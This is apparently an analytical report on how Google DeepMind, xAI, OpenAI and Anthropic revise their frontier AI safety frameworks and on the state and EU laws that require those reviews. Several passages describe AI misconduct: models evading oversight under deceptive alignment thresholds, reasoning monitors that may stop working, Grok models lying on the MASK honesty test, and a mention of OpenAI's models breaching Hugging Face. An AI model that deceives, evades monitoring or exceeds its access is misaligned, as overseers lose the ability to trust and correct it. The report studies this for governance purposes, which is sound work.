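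The table applies the five-part test. The dates come from Google DeepMind's list of versions, and the reasons from its announcements.

| Version | Published | Scheduled | Reason given | Evidence cited | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | – | First version | – | New |
| 2.0 | 4 Feb 2025 | No | Work with experts, use on Gemini 2.0 | RAND's security levels, research on safety cases | Tightened and loosened |
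| 3.0 | 22 Sep 2025 | No | Lessons from use, evolving best practice | Its own research on manipulation | Tightened and loosened |
| 3.1 | 17 Apr 2026 | No, 158 days before the deadline | To spot less extreme risks sooner | None | Mostly tightened |

According to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), version 3.1 was still the newest on 23 September 2026, and no later version appears to have followed by 5 December. The next review is due by 17 April 2027.

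### Version 2.0 and the missing test interval

Much of the first revision was planned in advance. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind had listed possible additions, including protection against misaligned AI, coverage of chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, and safeguards matched to each threshold. Version 2.0, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), included most of these. Google DeepMind (2025) attributed the update to work with outside experts and to its experience applying the framework to models such as Gemini 2.0, but it cited no test result in that explanation. The timing also had a political side, since Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that an international summit in Paris, the deadline companies had accepted at Seoul, was a week away.

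Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". Version 2.0 recommended a level on RAND's security scale for each: level 2 for weapons and cyberattacks, level 3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and level 4 for models that fully automate it. The company also said its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It dropped that condition in version 3.0, which made the commitment firmer.

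The new section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control, had two thresholds. A model reaches the first when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, the company can't rule out a serious loss of control. The safeguard for this threshold is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. A model reaches the second when such monitoring no longer works, and the company did not yet have a safeguard for that.

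The revision also removed the fixed testing interval. Under version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). It also planned to set early warnings at least one interval before each threshold, so that a model that passed one round of tests without a warning shouldn't cross the threshold before the next. Version 2.0 kept the warnings, now called alert thresholds, but promised only to test "regularly". Without a known interval, an outsider can't check whether the warnings would come early enough.

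The pause commitment weakened too. Under the 2024 version, if a model triggered a warning before safeguards were ready, the company "would put on hold" deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. Under version 2.0, its response "may involve" a pause. Version 3.0 omits that sentence. It requires an internal body to approve safeguards before deployment but lets development continue.

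Version 2.0 dropped the threshold for autonomy, which covered self-replication. Google DeepMind said that the new misalignment section covered most of the danger and that misuse of this ability needed no heightened deployment safeguards. Anthropic had downgraded its equivalent threshold in October 2024, and OpenAI stopped tracking self-replication in April 2025. The three companies reached similar conclusions within six months, and none published a test result to support its decision. They may have learned from each other's threat analysis, or Anthropic's change may have made it easier for the other two to follow.

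### Version 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Version 3.0 is the best test of whether regular revisions reflect evidence, because a model had come close to a threshold under the framework's earlier text. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier model, reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company at first couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the main threshold, but further analysis convinced it that the model had not.

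Under version 2.0, a model crossed the threshold if it gave a poorly resourced actor "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". In version 3.0 the model must give such actors, or moderately resourced ones, help that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The new wording covers more people but measures a different outcome. In simplified form:

additional expected harm = (chance of a successful attack with the model − chance without generative AI) × harm if the attack succeeds

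A model could double an amateur's ability to carry out an attack and still add little expected harm, if few amateurs attempt one or other obstacles stop them. Google DeepMind acknowledged that estimates of such harm are "highly uncertain" because little historical data exists.

Gemini 3 Pro, the first model in the new series, did not reach even the alert threshold under the new wording. Yet it did notably better than Deep Think on a test about cloning DNA in the laboratory, and about as well as earlier models on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The new definition therefore probably explains more of the result than any change in ability.

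Google DeepMind defends the new threshold as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". This is plausible, because a model can answer biology questions correctly without helping anyone make a weapon. Experts who tried to get dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mainly saved time. The company also left its weapons safeguards in place as a precaution, so the new wording had little immediate effect on them. Under the new definitions, Gemini 3 Pro still reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks after solving 11 of 12 hard challenges, though it solved none of 13 newer ones from start to finish.

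Even so, Google DeepMind rewrote the threshold after Deep Think came close to reaching it, and explained the change only in general terms. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the company had "sharpened" the definitions to identify the most critical threats, but they did not mention Deep Think. Assessing the same model under both definitions would show how much difference the new wording makes.

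Other edits in version 3.0 both tightened and loosened the framework. Google DeepMind had required a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable, before the general release of a model that had crossed a threshold. It now required one before any external release of such a model, and before large internal deployments of models past the AI research thresholds. But it could now also count the weak safeguards on a rival's public model as a reason to accept a given risk. OpenAI had adopted a similar provision five months earlier.

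### How manipulation became a threshold

Version 3.0 added a threshold for harmful manipulation, the change with the clearest link to research. Flynn and colleagues wrote that it builds on the company's work on how generative AI manipulates people. In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind named a 2024 paper by El-Sayed and colleagues as the basis for its threat model. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm caused by persuasive AI. Process harms occur when a system bypasses someone's reasoning, whatever that person then decides. Outcome harms are the results, such as financial loss, physical injury or damage to democracy.

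Google DeepMind kept only outcome harms because the framework deals with severe harm. A model crosses the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts over the course of its interactions, and if severe additional harm would reasonably result. The company's own experts chose which contexts to study. Google DeepMind labelled the threshold "exploratory" and recommended only level 2 security, reasoning that manipulation causes harm relatively slowly and that society can defend itself.

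The first published use came two months later, in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than methods without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and it did not reach the alert threshold. The comparison with earlier models is reassuring about the latest release but has little bearing on the threshold, which Google DeepMind defines relative to a world without generative AI. A series of models could reach the threshold through small improvements, even if none was significantly more effective at manipulation than the one before it.

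This history also shows that evidence can take a long time to affect a regularly revised framework. El-Sayed and colleagues published their paper in April 2024, a month before version 1.0, and Google DeepMind thanked El-Sayed for contributing to that version. The framework didn't include the threshold until its third edition, about 17 months after the paper. Some of the delay may have been necessary, because a classification of harms doesn't tell a company how to test for them. But the research was available before both earlier versions came out, so their timing didn't cause the delay.

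OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its framework in April 2025, five months before Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own. The abilities of AI models can hardly explain both decisions. OpenAI wanted to track dangers it could already measure, whereas Google DeepMind was willing to set a provisional threshold and improve the measurements later. Google DeepMind's approach has at least produced more testing. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) spends about eleven pages on the assessment against the manipulation threshold, five on weapons and two on cyberattacks.

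### Tracked levels and stronger security

Version 3.1 introduced tracked capability levels, a second tier of thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not "severe". When a model reaches a tracked level, Google DeepMind must assess the remaining risk and apply safeguards in proportion to it. Alert thresholds, by contrast, only indicate that a model is approaching a critical level.

One of the two tracked levels covers weapons. It restores some of the protection lost when the framework moved to severe expected harm, because a model that makes smaller attacks more likely now triggers its own duties. The other level covers stealth and situational awareness, and reuses the first deceptive alignment threshold almost word for word. This level is the clearest case in the framework's history of a duty becoming firmer. In version 3.0, the company called the deceptive alignment section "illustrative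 only" and set no criteria for accepting the risk. Now, once a model reaches the level, the company must carry out periodic assessments that include high-risk internal uses, and add safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable.

Google DeepMind also raised the recommended security for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation to "Security Level 2+". This adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state attackers, through measures such as dedicated insider risk teams, simulated attacks and round-the-clock incident response. These measures are only examples, and Google DeepMind may accept a lower level if it judges the existing security adequate. Anthropic, by contrast, had narrowed its ASL-3 standard in May 2025 by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers.

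Version 3.1 added new material but also loosened the requirement to reassess updated models. Under version 3.0, the company had to reassess an updated model if it had meaningful new abilities or performed materially better. Under version 3.1, reassessment is required only if the company also believes that the improvement could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The company therefore has to form a view of the risk before deciding whether to assess it in full, although it may run lighter tests first.

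The company announced version 3.1 only in a short addition to the September 2025 post. It cited no incident or test result as a reason for the tracked levels or the stronger security. Gemini 3 Pro's cyber alert would have been an obvious reason to improve security, and may have been one, but the company did not publicly link the two.

### Who decides

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a personal assessment by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes the tracked levels and the higher security standard. Its main criticism is that almost everything still depends on Google DeepMind's internal judgment. The company has not explained what separates "significant" from "severe" harm, or which tests would show that a model has reached the stealth level. The new governance section is a single paragraph about clearly allocated responsibilities, and it does not specify who can block a release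 or what happens when teams disagree. In version 2.0, the company named three internal councils that might approve its response to an alert, but it removed the names in version 3.0.

The best reply is that judgment is unavoidable. Google DeepMind concedes in the framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is young. Fixed tests also become less informative over time, and by November 2025 the company had retired all but one of its cyber evaluations for this reason. Outside specialists test its models using their own methods, and the company has published unwelcome results, including both alerts. Judgment can also lead to caution, as when Google initially withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public in September 2026 (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

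This is a good defence of using judgment, but it doesn't justify making the judgment so hard to check. Version 2.0 gave an example of what would meet the threshold for accelerating AI research, a doubling of progress relative to 2020 to 2024 rates. Version 3.0 replaced it with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In the October 2026 report on Argon, Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. METR could check Anthropic's assessment against a fixed limit, a doubling of the rate of progress, but outsiders can't check Google DeepMind's in the same way because its threshold no longer has a number.

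Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a Russian technology news report, described a plan to move 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks from DeepMind to the Google unit responsible for public policy and government relations, starting in September 2026. The framework assigns decisions only to "the appropriate governance function", so Google could make the move without amending it.

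## The Seoul deadline and xAI's missed revision date

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks without a deadline. Most other developers published theirs because of a deadline they had accepted at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. It led about half of the companies that didn't yet have a framework to publish one. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, met the deadline by publishing a draft on the day the next summit opened, but then missed the date it had set itself for a revision.

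### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, those without a framework would publish one before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Under the main terms, as summarized in the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company would define the thresholds at which a risk becomes "intolerable" unless mitigated, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. The companies also agreed to keep reviewing their internal governance and to be open about how they carried out the commitments, but set no dates for either.

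Four more companies joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a public list of the frameworks, makes it possible to sort all twenty signatories by when they first published:

| First framework | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 3 |
| Summer 2024 | Magic, Naver | 2 |
| Within two weeks of the Paris summit's opening | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (draft) | 6 |
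| By March 2025 | Nvidia | 1 |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| None by late 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 6 |

IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The deadline clearly affected when companies published. Of the nine that published after Seoul, at least six did so in the four weeks around the Paris opening. If the nine had chosen their dates at random between the Seoul summit and the start of March 2025, only about one would have published in those four weeks. The effect also ended quickly. When METR updated its list in late 2025, the six companies that had missed the deadline by more than a few weeks still had published nothing.

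A deadline works well for a first document because anyone can check whether the document exists, but it does much less to improve the content. On 19 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the commitment. METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. Cohere had written mainly about risks to its business customers, such as insecure code and discriminatory outputs, rather than the catastrophic risks discussed at Seoul.

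Amazon, Meta and Microsoft went further. Meta promised to stop developing a model that reached the company's critical threshold if it couldn't mitigate the risk. Microsoft rates models from low to critical on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. Amazon requires senior leaders to approve the safeguards before it releases a model that has crossed a threshold.

None of this separates the effect of the date from the effect of the summit. Ministers and journalists were going to be in Paris asking who had kept the promise, and a company with nothing to show would have been embarrassed in public. There was no similar event for revisions. Microsoft expected its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) to be "revised significantly over time", and Meta called its own framework a first iteration. G42, an Emirati company, promised to have an annual external review and to define a higher threshold whenever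 a model reached an existing one. Yet METR's late 2025 list gave a date of last update for only four of the twelve frameworks, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The other eight companies still had their first version, which for Magic and Naver was more than a year old.

### xAI's three months

xAI (2025) published an eight-page draft on 10 February. It applied only to "future models not currently in development", so it placed no duties on any model that xAI had built or was building. The thresholds were placeholders. For each of six tests of dangerous knowledge or hacking skill, xAI wrote "X%" and an example figure, and promised to choose the real numbers in a later version. It planned to release that version "within three months".

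Ten days later xAI posted a second draft. It added an exception that let Grok, xAI's model, answer otherwise restricted requests if the information was already easy to find, for instance through an internet search. xAI still called the text the "first draft iteration" and did not mark the change.

The three months ended on 10 May without a new version, according to *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025), which cited the Midas Project's findings. In July xAI launched Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, and *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) noted the missing documentation. xAI published the finished framework on 20 August, 102 days late. It had met a deadline that coincided with an international summit but missed one it had chosen itself, when nobody was assembled to ask about it. One case can't settle the matter,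 but it suggests that xAI met the first deadline more because of the audience in Paris than because of the date.

### Whether the delay improved the text

The table compares the draft with the August version and the one xAI adopted in June 2026. MASK tests whether a model lies under pressure.

| | February 2025 draft | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models only | Current models | Current models |
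| Limit on dangerous knowledge | Example figures for six tests | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries | No number |
| Limit on dishonesty | Example figure of under 50% on MASK | Under 50% on MASK | No number |
| Tests of what a model values | Four example limits, including on power-seeking | Dropped | No number |
| Outside experts attack the safeguards | Promised | Not promised | Not promised |
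| Imminent serious threat | "Would immediately notify" law enforcement | "May notify" if xAI thinks it warranted | Reports to authorities when the law requires it |
| Next revision | Within three months | "Continuously" | "Periodically" |

The August version of xAI's framework improved how the company dealt with biological and chemical weapons. xAI had worked with outside specialists to identify five critical steps in making such weapons, and it now used filters to stop Grok from helping with them. The limit of 1 in 20 was new and applied to models already in use.

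On loss of control, the extra time produced almost nothing. xAI's only limit was a 50% lying rate on the MASK test, which had been an example in February and was now the rule. xAI had dropped the tests of whether a model values power or resists correction. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has little to do with the danger. In a typical MASK question, a model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. A model that lies here is being too obliging to its employer, which is a different fault from secretly pursuing its own goals. A model with secret goals could pass by answering honestly. The 50% limit is also looser than it sounds, because evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases but was honest in only 14%.

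AI Lab Watch considered the loss of the draft's test thresholds the biggest change between the two texts. That gives the draft slightly too much credit, because its numbers were only examples and several were already out of date. xAI had suggested 30% on a hacking test where the best existing model scored 35%, and 65% on a biosecurity test where GPT-4, then almost two years old, had scored 82.2%. Still, Grok 4 scored well above the example figures for hacking, and the August framework contained no hacking limit. xAI relied instead on outside tests that placed its models below a human professional. These tests were recent evidence relevant to the duty in question, but without a limit, readers could not tell what result would change xAI's mind.

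METR's comparisons of the twelve frameworks give mixed evidence on whether xAI's August text improved on its draft. In March 2025 METR credited the draft with specifying when xAI would test its models, but not with accountability measures or conditions for halting a release. In December it credited the August text with accountability measures and halting conditions, but no longer with specifying when testing would happen. These comparisons are only a rough guide, because METR also changed its classification of Meta on testing while Meta was still on its first version.

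Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Midas Project analysis, that xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, one week after its framework came out. The model scored 71.9% for dishonesty on MASK, above xAI's own limit of 50%. xAI said the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding, but the framework contains no such exception. Gallagher replied that loss of control is arguably a greater risk in a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

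### Two revisions that followed the law

xAI issued its next version on 30 December 2025, two days before California's law on frontier AI took effect. It renamed the document and declared that it complied with the law. Most of the text was the same as in August, including both numerical limits, but some duties became stricter. xAI adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, where its own had started at more than 100 deaths. It also added a trigger clause, promising to update the framework before launching major new capabilities and in response to incidents.

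An incident came almost immediately, when Grok's sexualised images caused a scandal in early January. xAI did not publish another version of its framework until 30 June 2026, and the four risks that version covers do not include sexual images. The company could fairly argue that the framework is about mass casualties and loss of control, and that such images belong in other policies. But xAI had never defined "incident", so outsiders could not tell whether the scandal had triggered the clause.

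xAI (2026) based the June text on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and took over much of its terminology. The company now has to carry out a full risk assessment at least once a year and review its security goal as often. It added harmful manipulation as a risk, and it may proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. In exchange, readers lost both of the numbers that they could have checked. The earlier trigger clause gave way to a promise to review the framework "periodically", and events such as a serious incident now prompt smaller evaluations that xAI "may" conduct.

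Of the four revisions after the first draft, only the August one had a due date, and it was late. xAI dropped the numerical limits in June without citing a new test result. The timing and wording of the last two versions fit new legal requirements much better than new findings about Grok.

### Changes that nobody announced

xAI's frameworks have no change log, so readers have to find the differences themselves. Even a printed date can mislead. AI Lab Watch noticed that xAI had altered Grok 4's model card, the document describing the model's tests, on 21 or 22 August 2025. The company removed every mention of testing by the UK AI Security Institute, including a finding that Grok 4 without safeguards could plausibly help a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon. It didn't announce the edit, and the card still gave 20 August as the date of its last update.

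Anthropic has done something similar outside its framework. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, the Midas Project found that the company had deleted, apparently without notice, several promises it made with the US government in 2023, including one to share information about managing AI risks.

*Silent Revision* (2026) compares earlier and later passages of the frameworks more systematically and classifies each change by whether the company disclosed it, separating out cases that don't fit a simple yes or no. Anthropic openly announced that version 3.0 of its policy ended its unilateral commitment to pause, so that change counts as disclosed. The same revision removed a commitment about deleting a model's weights. Anthropic had announced that it was giving up hard unilateral commitments in general but hadn't mentioned this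 one, so *Silent Revision* classes it separately.

Comparing dated versions of a framework also shows what was happening when a company changed a requirement. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework required a new risk assessment after a "material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project asked for one, Google first pointed to its evaluations of the earlier model and later said it had done additional tests. Sixty-four days after the release, Google DeepMind loosened the risk assessment requirement in version 3.1 of the framework. The dispute may have had nothing to do with the edit, but readers need both texts and their dates to ask whether it did.

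Comparing texts has its own limit, because it misses changes that a company makes to a duty by reinterpreting it. xAI did this when it exempted its coding model. OpenAI did much the same in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High in cybersecurity. Its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment for such a model. OpenAI left the text unchanged but called it ambiguous, and said the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both found the wording clear.

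An archive of the framework texts themselves is easy to keep. METR's *Published company policies* now lists every version of Anthropic's policy by month. Exact dates would be better, since Anthropic issued versions 3.1 and 3.2 in April of the same year.

### After Paris

No government appears to have checked whether the Seoul signatories kept their frameworks up to date, either after the Paris summit or after the next one, in New Delhi in February 2026. The UK government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has been updated once, on 7 February 2025, to add the later signatories. The closest thing to an official review is the International AI Safety Report 2026, the work of more than 100 experts. According to Gallagher's summary, twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, but how well the frameworks work remains uncertain, and outsiders have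 done little to assess compliance. Otherwise, METR, the Midas Project and individual critics have done the checking, and they can embarrass a company but can't demand its records.

On 29 September 2026, technology executives signed a voluntary agreement, the Accord on Super Intelligence, at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts six AI companies among the signatories. The companies committed to internal controls, routine stress tests, independent evaluators and board oversight, according to Leong (2026), in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*. The accord is not legally binding. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it is meant to bind the companies morally and leaves room for later federal legislation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's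 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The reported terms do not appear to set a date for reviewing the accord or for the companies to show that they have carried it out. At Seoul, the companies had at least accepted one deadline.

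## Laws that make companies review their own frameworks

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments could decide for themselves when to revise their frameworks. California, New York, Illinois and the EU have since adopted texts that require the largest developers to review theirs every year. In the three states, a company can meet that duty by deciding that nothing needs to change, and it doesn't have to publish that decision. If it makes an important change, it must publish its reasons. But OpenAI and Anthropic handle legal requirements in documents separate from their main policies, so these duties probably affect the main policies much less than the laws' wording suggests.

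### What the four texts require

California acted first, when its governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies the framework duties to any "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

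New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended review clause, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), matches California's word for word. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the first of these laws to require outside audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

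The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the EU's counterpart. Companies sign the Code voluntarily and can use it to show they comply with the AI Act's duties for models that pose systemic risk.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | August 2025, for signatories' new models |
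| Scheduled review | At least once a year | At least once a year | At least once a year | Every 12 months after a model's release |
| Events that force an earlier review | Only those the company chooses | Only those the company chooses | Only those the company chooses | Anything that materially undermines the framework or the company's adherence to it |
| Publishing and justifying changes | Material changes, within 30 days | Material changes, within 30 days | Material changes, within 30 days | Reasons for every update in a change log; full text to the AI Office within five business days |
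| Who checks | Attorney general | Attorney general, new state office | Yearly independent auditor, attorney general, state emergency agency | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Fines under the AI Act |

The state laws don't specify any event that requires an early review. A framework must describe how the company revisits it, including "any criteria that trigger updates", so a company can choose its own triggers or have none. Under California law, an incident like the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would not by itself require a company to review its framework.

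Signatories of the Code must assess their framework early if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined it or will do so. Examples include a change in how the company develops models, safeguards that have become less effective, and serious incidents or near misses. The incidents can involve "similar models", so one company's accident can lead to a review at another. But the company decides whether such grounds exist, and an incident counts only if it probably indicates that a model's risks are unacceptable.

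The Code is also the only one of the four texts that specifies what a review must cover. A signatory must assess whether its framework suits its models as they are now and as it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. It must also identify any breaches of the framework since the last assessment, explain them, and plan how to prevent more. Separately, it must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier it has reached so far. Looking ahead partly makes up for the slowness of a yearly cycle, because waiting months to review new evidence does little harm if the last review anticipated it.

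### What happens if a company skips its review

None of the state laws lists a missed review as a violation that carries a penalty. *California SB 53* (2025) penalizes four failures: not publishing or submitting a required document, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or the framework, not reporting an incident, and not complying with one's own framework. New York's law has the same list, and Illinois's adds not obtaining the yearly audit.

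A company can be penalised indirectly for skipping a review. If its framework promises a yearly review and the company doesn't do one, it has broken its own framework, and the attorney general can sue. A company whose framework set no schedule would be harder to penalise.

Illinois is the state most likely to detect a missed review. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028 to check its compliance with the section that contains the review clause. The auditor sees unredacted material, can't have a financial interest in the company, and must describe any material deviations from the law. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. But the auditor checks compliance, so an audit could confirm that a review took place without addressing whether its conclusion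 was sensible.

New York's Department of Financial Services could plausibly go further by making companies submit the results of their reviews. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* points out that the department can write its own rules, including extra reporting requirements.

In the EU, fines apply to breaches of the AI Act, not of the Code. A signatory that skips an assessment hasn't broken the law for that reason alone, but it will find it harder to show that it complies with the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine general-purpose AI providers that breach their duties. The Next Web reported that month that the maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, that is far more than any of the state penalties.

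### Reasons for changing a rule but not for keeping it

These laws differ mainly in whether they require companies to review their frameworks, to justify changes to them, or both. A company can satisfy a review requirement by recording that nothing needs to change, and a justification requirement applies only once the company changes something. Under a law with both requirements, a company must publicly explain any change to a rule but needs at most a private note to keep the rule as it is.

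Having to publish reasons for changes makes it harder for companies to weaken their frameworks quietly. In April 2025, before any of these laws applied, OpenAI dropped its promise of independent audits without mentioning it in its announcement or change log. If a company made a similar change today to the framework California law requires, and the change counted as material, it would have to publish a reason within 30 days. Journalists, competitors and the attorney general could then question that reason.

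The same rule applies to improvements, though. Suppose a company finds that its threshold for hacking ability is too high to catch a dangerous model. To lower the threshold, it has to publish a justification, which may amount to admitting that the old threshold was unsafe while a model released under it is still on sale. If it leaves the threshold alone, it doesn't have to publish anything, so its lawyers might well advise it to wait.

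This deterrent is probably modest, because writing a paragraph takes little work compared with the testing and discussion behind a serious revision. Anthropic publicly logs its changes, usually with reasons, and still issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. But it gave those reasons voluntarily, and a company may be more cautious about an explanation that the law requires.

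The state laws may also deter weakening only modestly, because they set no standard for a justification. A company needn't cite evidence, so "operational experience" might be enough. The company also decides first whether a change is "material", which SB 53 doesn't define (DLA Piper, 2025). The Code avoids that problem by requiring reasons for every update. The states' best protection against invented reasons is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, although it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

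xAI's revision of June 2026 is an early test of the duty to justify. xAI had declared that its previous version complied with California's law, and the new one removed both of its numerical limits, which is hard to describe as immaterial. If this was still the company's framework for California, xAI had to publish a justification by 30 July. The framework has no change log, but the law would have allowed xAI to publish its reasons elsewhere.

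Legislators could remove the imbalance by requiring companies to publish a short explanation after every review, including reviews that change nothing. This would place little burden on the companies.

### How OpenAI plans to review its compliance document

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. The document is the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code. The last section explains how OpenAI will update the document.

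Any of seven officers or groups can propose a change to OpenAI's framework, including the Safety Advisory Group, the head of preparedness and the general counsel. The company's legal department oversees the process with other staff and decides which updates are necessary. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, the subsidiary responsible for complying with the Code. OpenAI promises to publish those updates, with justifications, in a change log within 30 days.

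OpenAI will also assess the framework at least once every 12 months, counting from the "Effective Dates" of SB 53 and the Code. The legal department decides which factors matter, such as changes in the law, new model capabilities, new safeguards, incidents elsewhere in the industry, and new standards. The assessment must consider whether the framework is still adequate. If OpenAI finds that it hasn't followed its framework under the Code, it will draw up a plan to correct this.

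On paper this procedure is better than the one in OpenAI's main policy, the Preparedness Framework, which contains only a promise of a yearly review, because the compliance document lists the kinds of evidence a reviewer should consider. But the legal department is in charge, so the review may mostly check whether the document satisfies the law. That is a natural aim for a compliance document, and safety staff can propose changes, but lawyers are not the best people to decide whether a threshold for cyberattacks has become obsolete.

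OpenAI's public text also falls short of the Code in places. The Code requires signatories to give reasons for every update, but OpenAI promises reasons only for material updates. The Code also requires early assessments when something undermines the framework. OpenAI says it will carry out assessments every 12 months "and based on factors considered by OpenAI's legal function", which may or may not mean extra assessments after an incident. The full framework, which the AI Office can see, may be stricter.

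OpenAI reviews its reports on individual models more often than its framework. For its most capable models, it will decide every six months whether to update the report it prepared under the Code. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if it considers the model similarly safe or safer under the Code's criteria. New evidence may therefore appear in a model report well before it affects the framework.

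The legal requirements seem to have led OpenAI to cover a risk it had dropped. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but the compliance document includes harmful manipulation as one of its four risks. The Code is probably the reason, since xAI added the same risk when it based its own framework on the Code. OpenAI has done little about manipulation so far. It calls its approach "exploratory", sets no capability tiers for the risk, and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

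### Why the companies keep two documents

OpenAI and Anthropic give similar reasons for separating legal compliance from their main policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Its compliance document covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework sets for severe harm. However, the compliance document applies only to models that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on computing power.

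Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is meant to focus on the company's "most central measures" rather than cover every legal obligation. It uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats, a much higher threshold than SB 53's definition. Anthropic therefore handles the legal requirements in "separate compliance frameworks".

These are sensible reasons. A company with a single document might have to rewrite its whole safety policy whenever a state adopted a new definition. It might also hesitate to promise more than the law requires if breaking the extra promise could lead to a lawsuit.

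The drawback is that the penalties then apply to the document with the weaker promises. The top cyber tier in OpenAI's compliance document describes almost the same capabilities as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework, but the compliance document has no explicit equivalent of that framework's rule to halt development. It only rules out deploying a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable. If California's attorney general can enforce only the compliance document, OpenAI could break the halt rule without violating its "own frontier AI framework".

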